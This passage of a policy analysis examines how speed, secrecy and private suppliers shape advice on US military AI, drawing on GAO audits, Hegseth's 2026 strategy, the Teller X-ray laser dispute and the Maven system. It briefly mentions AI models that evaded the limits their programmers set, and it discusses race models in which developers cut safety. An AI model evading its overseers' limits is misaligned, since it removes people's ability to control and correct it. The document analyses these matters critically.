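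With the same numbers, treating uncertainty unevenly can change an adviser's recommendation. Suppose experts put the chance that the rival is racing between 10% and 50%, and the chance that the programme works between 50% and 100%. An adviser who uses the most alarming figure for the rival and the most hopeful one for the programme gets an expected loss of 40 from racing and 50 from holding back, so he recommends racing. If he also used the most pessimistic figure for the programme, the expected loss from racing would rise to 65, and he would recommend holding back.

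### Cost growth in American weapons programmes

In the example, the price of the programme is certain, but in practice the estimated price is often too low. The Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and schedules since 1990, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). In 2009, GAO auditors found that major programmes were $296 billion over their original estimates, according to Rutherford's *GAO*, a report for the trade publication Defense Daily.

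These totals need careful interpretation. The Pentagon's cost estimates for 85 major programmes rose by $64 billion, or 4%, between 2018 and 2019, but the main cause, according to HSToday, was a decision to buy more of some weapons. A single programme can also account for most of an increase. In June 2025 GAO reported that estimates for 30 programmes had risen by $49.3 billion, of which the Sentinel nuclear missile accounted for more than $36 billion.

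The Pentagon's attempts to go faster are more relevant to AI than the overall totals. Since 2018 it has put some programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 began with technology that was not ready. Seven of the eight programmes then on the fast track still needed more development, and some of the programmes GAO reviewed were ending without producing anything troops could use.

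After three attempts over eight years, the Army's expensive augmented-reality headset programme had produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions. They do not meet soldiers' needs, so the Army will store them and perhaps use some for tests. DARPA made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when it started building a driverless vehicle before anyone had a computer fast enough to steer it as planned.

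Most of these programmes are for ships, aircraft and missiles, which are much harder to change than software. A portal to an existing chatbot carries little of the same risk, because the chatbot already works for millions of people. The programmes' record is a better guide to the risks of drone swarms or battle-management software, which engineers still have to develop and connect to weapons.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

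Pete Hegseth set out his case for speed in a six-page AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and begins seven "pace-setting projects". One is the chatbot portal GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

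In the strategy, Hegseth judged that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He estimated neither risk, and he presented the comparison for staff to accept rather than check. He also applied it to all seven projects. He is probably right about a chatbot that drafts memos, since a bad draft wastes an hour. But an agent that helps choose targets could kill the wrong people, and whether speed is worth that risk is a separate question.

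The strategy also claims that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. A country that is ahead can lose its lead, but it usually has more time for testing than one that is behind. Hegseth wants updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", but he does not discuss whether an adversary might speed up its own programmes in reply. The public text gives no total cost, although some projects are in a classified annex.

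The strategy's measures of success favour speed. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must report every month on how quickly the seven projects deploy systems and complete each round of development and use. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Abou-Elias and Hartung complain that Hegseth measures success by adoption instead of reliability or performance, which is slightly unfair because mission impact could include performance. But mission impact is much harder to measure than the number of users, and the strategy does not require a count of errors or accidents.

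Officers also have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps, because military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy will face a budget review.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may want the board to help engineers get access to a test range sooner, which would make systems safer, or he may see the tests themselves as the obstacle. His speech at SpaceX three days later did not settle which he meant. He called barriers to "test and evaluation" operational risks and promised to blow them up, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

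The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI by memorandum in 2020, so the board can apparently waive them too. In the same speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law. His definition leaves out an off switch and engineers' ability to audit a system, both of which the 2020 principles require.

Hegseth also ordered arrangements with suppliers that allow the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A newer model may be more capable and may fix known faults, but it can also behave differently from the old one, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Testing, security approval and training all have to fit into the 30 days unless the supplier gives the Pentagon early access. Because the ability to meet this deadline is a "primary procurement criterion", a supplier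 that wants two more months to check its model for military work is at a disadvantage.

### The testing rules of June 2026

President Trump signed a broader order on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires "rigorous" measures to check that systems are secure and work properly. These include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. AI systems must be:

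- **Reliable:** they perform as required under given conditions.
- **Robust:** they keep working in varied circumstances, including some outside their intended use.
- **Steerable:** people can shape their internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor what they do and correct it.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. He gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The October deadline came almost nine months after Hegseth set a 30-day target for new models, so the Pentagon chose its pace before it had agreed how to test them.

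Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes policy more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, because Trump rescinded a Biden administration memorandum. The privacy group EPIC makes a similar criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees a turn towards caution and points to the testing rules. He attributes this turn partly to AI models that had evaded the limits their programmers set, and partly to the government's dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use its models.

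The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the memorandum with. It is less restrictive than Biden's policy and more cautious than Hegseth's January strategy. It also outranks the strategy, and Trump told agencies to align their policies with the memorandum, so a waiver board should not be able to ignore testing altogether. But the memorandum sets no minimum test score or duration, and does not expressly forbid agencies from using a system before testing is complete. Its effect will depend on the testing methods and on whether there are enough staff to apply them.

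### What the auditors found in October 2026

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which promotes the department's rules for safe and lawful AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In January, Hegseth had ordered special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI talent across the department.

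In 2022 the Pentagon drew up 64 tasks for putting its principles into practice, and by April 2026 it had not completed 29 of them. A council that was supposed to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told auditors that during the gap they had run into difficulties that more cooperation could have eased.

That lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his strategy did not cause it. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. But the reorganisation placed the chief digital and AI officer, whose office includes the division, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael must also set up the Barrier Removal Board. He is therefore responsible both for waiving requirements and for the small staff who promote responsible AI.

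The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. The results appear in an NPR story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in real operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Trump's definition of a controllable system includes monitoring.

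Identifying a risk is usually a good sign, so the four teams that reported none may deserve more attention than the six that did. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February. The survey shows that some teams are neglecting the guidelines, but not how many teams are doing so across the department, or whether any of their systems has caused harm.

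The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report was then only eight days old.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* presents responsible AI as a way to go faster, since troops will adopt a system sooner if they trust it. This is plausible, and it may appeal to officials who would ignore an argument about ethics. But it conveniently suggests that nobody has to choose between speed and responsibility. Thoroughly testing a targeting system takes time, and commanders will sometimes want the system before testing is finished.

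### The case for moving fast

Delay can lead to deaths. GAO itself notes that every month of delay leaves soldiers using older and less capable equipment. If AI would help them find an enemy missile launcher sooner, some may die while a committee reviews the software. According to Trump's memorandum, AI can also make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. If that is true, delay also harms civilians.

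Deterrence may matter even more. A rival that believes American forces are falling behind might start a war it would otherwise avoid, and such a war could kill far more people than faulty software. Some advocates of speed therefore treat falling behind as extremely harmful, which lowers the threshold in the illustrative example. Trump also says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. He gives no evidence, but if he is right, American restraint would probably not persuade them to hold back.

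The complaint about slow procurement is well founded, and the auditors, who have no financial interest in selling weapons, share it. Major weapons programmes now take over twelve years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Hegseth calls it unacceptable that the Pentagon's staff and committees work in cycles of months and years.

Some faults appear only when people use a system, which is why daily use by the Pacific Fleet helped DARPA's naval system in the 1980s. Hegseth wants similarly rapid feedback. Software makes this easier because developers can correct or withdraw it much faster than they can rebuild a ship.

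Many uses of AI are also harmless enough to try quickly. Michael says that AI can help draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon had to produce about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If it saved 195 hours on each, it would save about 273,000 hours, or the yearly work of around 140 people. That would be a useful but small gain for a department of three million people, and somebody would still have to check the reports.

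Defenders of military AI can also fairly ask critics to compare it with human analysts, who misidentify targets too when they are tired. An imperfect system that makes fewer mistakes than those analysts could save lives, and it would be wrong to wait for a perfect one.

These are good arguments for buying faster, trying low-risk tools early and testing sooner, but weaker arguments for testing less. GAO blames slow programmes largely on immature technology, on funding that the Pentagon secures before it knows what it needs, and on managers who measure success by money spent. Skipping tests would not fix any of these problems. GAO also wants the Pentagon to reform its testing policies so that engineers can test and improve a weapon in repeated rounds.

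### What evidence would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be a record of each requirement the Barrier Removal Board waived, the time this saved and any faults that appeared later. Systems with waivers would have to be compared with similar systems without them, since the board may give waivers mainly to simple ones. If the systems with waivers fail no more often, Hegseth is right that the requirements were mostly obstacles. If they fail more often, the Pentagon could compare the harm with the time saved.

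The Pentagon could also test the claim about precision directly by having analysts do the same task with and without AI, and counting wrong targets as well as right ones. The trials would need to include jamming, bad weather and an opponent who tries to deceive the software, because a system that works on a quiet test range may fail in a war.

Both sides also need to know how much delay testing causes. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, suppose that testing cuts the expected harm from accidents from 10 to 5, and the chance that the rival is racing is 30%. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, testing would be worthwhile unless the delay added more than about 17 percentage points to the chance of falling behind such a rival. If the rival is certainly racing, that threshold drops to 5 points. A two-week test of a model that the Pentagon will replace in a few months is unlikely to add that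 much risk, but a two-year test might.

Evidence about the rival is harder to get. Advocates of speed would have a stronger case if they could show that the rival is deploying AI that gives its forces a real advantage, and that a few months' lead would matter in a war. Spending totals and commercial benchmark scores don't establish either point.

Deterrence will probably remain a matter of judgement, because nobody can count the wars that a weapon prevented. The other questions are easier to study, but not with most of the figures that Hegseth ordered, because deployment will get faster and the number of users will rise whether or not the systems work. "Mission impact" could be more informative if the Pentagon defined it to include mistakes, and if the people who measured it did not depend on the result for their funding.

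## What does secrecy do to the quality of advice?

Governments have good reasons to keep some evidence about military AI secret. But secrecy makes bad advice harder to detect, because many of the people who might notice a mistake cannot see the evidence.

### Why governments keep military advice secret

Rivals read what a government publishes. In 1986 and 1987 the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories, produced about 39,000 reports and made over 60% of them public. GAO (1989) traced who had obtained 30 of its unclassified reports related to nuclear weapons and found that 68% of the recipients were overseas. Iraq, Israel and Pakistan had requested six of these reports. One report in the sample discussed how to improve a detonator used in most American nuclear weapons, and a single report like that could help a weapons programme. The auditors picked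 the 30 reports themselves, so the 68% may not hold for the rest.

The same concern applies to military AI, because an enemy who learned which images fool a targeting model could paint its vehicles to match. Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources. Officials want advisers to speak frankly, so American disclosure law lets agencies withhold some internal deliberations.

### How secrecy weakens advice

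Secrecy reduces the number of people who can check a claim. If each qualified reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in an estimate, five readers have a 41% chance of catching it, and fifty have a more than 99% chance. Real readers are not independent, so adding more helps less than this. But a few cleared specialists who trained together are especially likely to share the same wrong assumption.

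Secrecy also gives authority to whoever has access. An adviser can tell outside critics that they would change their minds if they had seen the evidence, and the critics cannot check whether this is true. Most people could not join the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 because they lacked access to the evidence. Officials may then treat access as expertise, although someone can read a secret report without understanding its physics.

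Secrecy can prevent people who know that a claim is wrong from publishing a rebuttal. An alarming conclusion can leak in one sentence without its evidence, but a rebuttal usually needs the classified details. Eisenhower had this problem when he could not publish the U-2 photographs.

A rival who cannot see a programme has to guess its size. Soviet secrecy in the 1950s contributed to the American overestimates, so it hurt the Soviet Union too. Competition can also increase secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing to build advanced AI is likely to make developers more secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

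### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, promoted the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray beams to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were studying the idea for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and Roy Woodruff managed the research.

Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, in December 1983. He reported that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Woodruff drafted a correction for Keyworth, saying that the agreement was only qualitative, that many questions about the physics remained open and that the laser was not ready for engineering.

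Woodruff never sent the letter, because Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he didn't. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Batzel explained that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller was a "technical optimist".

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Neither was a scientist, so Batzel's reason for trusting Keyworth's judgement did not apply to them. Teller described "Super-Excalibur", a much brighter laser that existed mainly in theory. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

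Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze in which he called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". He estimated that even reaching the original laser's brightness goal would cost about $150 million a year for several years, and that a full weapon would cost several billion dollars more. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send it, this time because he was discussing money with Nitze outside the normal budget process. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing.

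He had no opportunity to put his case to McFarlane and failed to get a meeting with William Casey, the head of the CIA. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985. Some of Wood's claims relied on test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect.

Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. The public learned of the dispute two years later, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released the letter of complaint he had sent to the University of California, which ran the laboratory. He would not say which claims were false. "You will never know", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), because the information was "legitimately classified".

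GAO's review only partly supported Woodruff. Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984, Woodruff told Keyworth and others in a memorandum that two of Teller's three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, although he added that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller and Wood had been.

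The Department of Energy had already commissioned its own inquiry, in which officials who had heard Teller's and Wood's claims said they had not been misled. Their statements are weak evidence, because few officials would readily admit they had been fooled. John Foster, one of the two investigators, had also once directed Livermore.

But GAO judged the claims against the laboratory's official statements, so it could show that Teller broadly agreed with Livermore's managers but not that any of them were right. It did not check his most dramatic claim, about the desk-sized device, against the laboratory's records. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim. GAO (1986) had separately found that the X-ray laser was still a research programme with many unresolved issues.

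Secrecy also limited the public version of GAO's review, which uses phrases such as "in the foreseeable future" in place of Livermore's target dates. Readers therefore cannot check how closely the official schedule matched Teller's.

The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon. This supports Woodruff's caution, although the programme received less money than Livermore had assumed in its schedules.

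Woodruff's director stopped his letters. Classification did not directly prevent them, since the people he wanted to write to were already receiving classified information about the laser. But because the research was secret, he could complain only through his managers, whereas in an open field he could have published his objections for other physicists to examine. This made the dispute an example of what C. P. Snow called closed politics.

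After GAO published its report, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called the report misleading and biased and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, though it accepted that some of the scientists might have changed their minds since (The Scientist, *National Lab Briefs*).

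### The lawsuit over the NSCAI

An advisory body can also work in secret without classifying anything. The NSCAI held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, held dozens of working-group meetings, and received more than 100 briefings. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), it opened none of the meetings to the public and published few details of them at the time.

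EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. In December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to release existing records on request (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2019).

The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under FACA, which requires open meetings. It also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would exempt the commission because FACA does not apply to committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal staff.

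In June 2020, McFadden rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He ruled that Congress could apply both laws to one body. The commissioners had other jobs and served a temporary organisation, so they were neither permanent nor part-time in the legal sense. If the government had been right, it could have avoided FACA by putting private citizens on the payroll for a few months. McFadden found that the commission had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

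Between January 2020 and February 2021, the commission released fourteen batches of records, including working-group papers, emails from Schmidt and four other commissioners, and an internal report on Chinese surveillance. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) describes an outside presentation that framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. Readers could see some of the material behind the commission's view of China, but the commission still withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure. FACA allows the same exemptions as the Freedom of Information Act, so McFadden's second ruling did not require the commission to release every record.

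The ruling on meetings also came late, when the commission had been meeting for almost fifteen months and had already sent Congress an interim report. The commission approved its final report nine months after the ruling. EPIC used the public comment process to ask for binding limits on AI. The commission recommended some safeguards, such as risk assessments and an independent auditor, but not the limits EPIC wanted. Openness let critics respond before the final vote, but there is little sign that it changed the main recommendations.

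The commission kept working after it opened its meetings, which suggests that it had closed more of them than security required. The parties settled in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported.

### The Pentagon in 2026

The AI strategy that the Department of War issued in January 2026 has seven public projects, but Hegseth also ordered staff to speed up "special initiatives" described in classified annexes. The public text does not give their number, purpose or cost. The Pentagon's AI office must rank them by speed and impact and report monthly to the deputy defence secretary and to Emil Michael. Michael is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, so he is in charge of speeding things up. Some of the initiatives probably need to be secret, but outside engineers cannot warn him that an initiative isn't ready if they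 don't know about it.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the leadership page on the office's redesigned website listed only two people, Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials.

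Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, complained that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail".

The redesign may have dropped the names by accident, or the Pentagon may have removed them to protect the officials, but it gave Vincent neither explanation. Because the names were public until recently, removing them is harder to justify on security grounds than hiding a weapon's weaknesses. Their removal affects advice because soldiers, suppliers and congressional staff who find a fault in Maven need to know whom to tell.

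Outsiders can still sue for records, but the process is slow. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in September, seeks records about the government's actions on advanced AI models. After EPIC sued the NSCAI, it waited four months to receive the first 105 pages.

### When knowing more increases the danger

Secrecy about capabilities might still make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a competition between teams to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

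- Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

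Each team may know every team's capability, only its own, or none at all. The teams then settle on safety levels that none would want to change alone.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. One has a capability of 1.8 and the other 1.7, and both know this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.3, and the rival could win with any safety level below 0.4. The leader therefore cuts its safety level, the rival cuts further, and they stop only when the rival's safety level reaches zero. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

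In the model, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. The leader knows it is strong and will probably win, so it chooses 0.9, and the chance of disaster is only 10%. It doesn't cut safety further because it doesn't know how close its rival is.

Knowing a rival's capability makes disaster less likely when the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, a leader who knows both can choose complete safety without losing the race. A leader who knows only its own would choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

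The paper's formulas average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, they give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say in their summary that danger rises the more teams know.

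The result also depends on the assumptions that the race has one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each unit of safety a team gives up improves its score by the same amount. It also assumes that the teams cannot make agreements and that the team with the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the last assumption by making a state with a better score more likely, but not certain, to win. They found that full information is riskier than private information only if a small lead nearly decides the race. In one of their simulations, full information became riskier once a lead of 0.1 gave more than about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, cutting safety gains a state less, and closely matched rivals who know each other's strength become careful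 sooner. They still found that the race was at least as safe when states knew nobody's capability, including their own, as when each knew only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects of secrecy. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. The Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, and the United States built far more than it otherwise might have. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

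Both models also assume that a state without information about its rival still knows the true range of possibilities. A real government in that position asks its advisers, who may give it a wrong number. In the earlier example, the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.3. If an adviser told the leader that the rival's capability was 1.4, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead of a rival that was actually far behind. This resembles the American position in 1960, when the Air Force greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

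At most, the model supports hiding capabilities from rivals. It does not support a government keeping test results from its own auditors, or a laboratory director stopping a correction from reaching officials who already know the secret.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

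## How do private suppliers influence the advice and the programmes?

The companies that build systems for a secret military AI programme often see the evidence behind it, but independent critics seldom do. A supplier knows how its model behaves, and it also earns more if the government buys more of it.

Suppliers can influence military AI in four ways. Their executives act as government advisers, other advisers invest in them, people move between jobs at suppliers and jobs in government, and armed forces come to depend on their systems. Any of these can create a conflict of interest, even if no one does anything wrong.

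### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who earlier led research at OpenAI. They joined as lieutenant colonels, an unusually high rank for people commissioned directly from civilian life, according to Task & Purpose. They serve as "senior advisors" on bringing technology into the Army quickly.

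Some of the new officers' companies had a lot to sell to the military. That same month the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and weeks later the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The officers almost certainly didn't cause either deal. Palantir had sold to the Army for years, and its agreement mostly combined existing contracts.

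The Army said the officers would stay out of projects from which they or their companies could gain. This rule works for contracts but less well for general advice. If Sankar persuades the Army to plan its operations with more AI, Palantir may benefit years later, even if he never discussed a Palantir product. The Army went on to commission three more executives in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026).

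Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had an executive on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) while it was recommending shared digital infrastructure for the Pentagon. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. They would probably have won it without those seats, because few other companies could do the work.

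### The Group of Personalities

The European Commission took similar advice on whether the EU should pay for defence research, something it had mostly avoided doing. In 2015 Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner responsible for industry, set up a sixteen-member Group of Personalities. Six were chief executives of the arms companies Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, MBDA and Saab. Two more ran Fraunhofer and TNO, research organisations that do some defence work. The rest included politicians and think-tank analysts.

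In February 2016 the group proposed a €3.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a smaller trial first. Its members argued that European governments had been cutting defence research and duplicating much of what was left.

The trial ran from 2017 to 2019 on a budget of €90 million. Its largest project, OCEAN2020, received about €35 million to test drones and unmanned vessels for watching the sea. Leonardo led the project, and its partners included Indra, MBDA, Saab, Fraunhofer and TNO. The European Defence Fund followed, with nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. About €2.7 billion of that is for research. This is less than the group had asked for, but the rest pays companies to develop equipment.

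These payments are weak evidence that a seat in the group helped a company win money. Europe has few large arms makers, and almost any defence programme would have paid them. Thales, a French company with no seat, also became one of the largest recipients. The executives are more likely to have influenced whether the fund existed and how big it was, which mattered to all of them. But governments also had their own reasons to spend more after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

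### Eric Schmidt's investments

Eric Schmidt invested in AI companies while he was chairing the NSCAI, CNBC reported in October 2022, a year after the commission closed. According to Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' copy of the report, *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*, he made the first investment five months after his appointment, in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to help companies manage freight. He made a handful of other direct investments in AI start-ups while chair.

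People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a private filing. Newsio (2022), which also carried the CNBC report, says the public could not see this filing and that his biography on the commission's website did not mention the investments. His spokesperson said he had "given full compliance on everything". Ethics experts told CNBC that he should not have made such investments while leading the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, and The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* also reported no evidence of an ethics breach.

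Schmidt may have followed the rules and still had a conflict of interest, because the rules let part-time advisers keep most of their investments. Beacon had little chance of profiting from the commission's work. The bigger issue is the $40 billion the commission requested for AI research, which would help the whole industry, so anyone with a stake in many AI companies could expect some of them to benefit. Schmidt also still owned billions of dollars of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Those shares were public knowledge, so readers could take them into account when judging his advice, but they couldn't do the same for investments they didn't know about.

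Secrecy about an adviser's interests can also make honest advisers less credible, as Morgan and Stocken's work on financial analysts suggests.

### Moving between office and industry

The Pentagon and its contractors often exchange staff. GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former Pentagon senior and acquisition officials in 2019.

Mark Esper was the arms company Raytheon's chief lobbyist until he became Army secretary in 2017. He later adopted the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles as defence secretary. Raytheon still owed him at least $1 million in deferred pay, due after 2022. At his confirmation hearing in July 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him to stay out of decisions on Raytheon for as long as he was defence secretary. He declined, saying that the Pentagon's career ethics officials had advised against it. Deferred pay probably gave him a weaker reason to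 favour Raytheon than shares would have, since the company owed him the money whether or not it won a particular contract.

Robert Work set up Project Maven, a military AI programme, in April 2017 as deputy defence secretary. He left office in July, joined Raytheon's board in August and later became vice chair of the NSCAI. His directorship was public, and nobody has shown that it changed the commission's advice. Still, officials who see colleagues take such posts have a reason to stay on good terms with contractors. Such influence is hard to detect because it would appear as a slightly more generous decision years before any job offer.

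### Maven becomes permanent

Once thousands of officers use a system every day, its supplier has influence without advising anyone. Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised that limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every American combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

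In a memorandum of 9 March, Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, writing that this would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary for deliberate, sustained development" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). He wanted the change complete by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called an ambitious deadline. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* says the decision locks in long-term use of Palantir's technology.

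Feinberg had a reasonable case, since software that forces use in a war needs steady maintenance, and Congress can examine a programme more easily when it has its own budget line than when it lives on temporary funding. But the decision also makes Palantir harder to replace. Suppose a competitor offered an equally good system for $50 million a year less, but switching would cost $300 million for retraining, new data connections and tests. The Pentagon would need six years to recover that cost, which is longer than its five-year budget plan. Palantir could therefore charge more than its competitor for years without losing the work.

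Dependence on a supplier also affects what officials can find out. An official considering whether to replace Maven has to ask how hard that would be, and Palantir's engineers know best. Commanders, too, may have little recent experience of working without it. The advice can therefore favour staying with Palantir even if everyone giving it is honest.

Heavy reliance on one system can also make it unclear who should catch a mistake. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Bloomberg later reported that some of the personnel involved had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Bloomberg also blamed flawed intelligence and outdated images. Palantir, Maven's supplier, replied that it was not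 responsible for the underlying data or for spotting problems in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It may be right on both points, but if officers trust the software to find targets and the supplier relies on officers to notice bad data, outdated images can go unnoticed.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Suppliers don't always want the armed forces to do more with their products. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven after its employees protested. The Pentagon continued with other companies, which was easier then because the project was still small.

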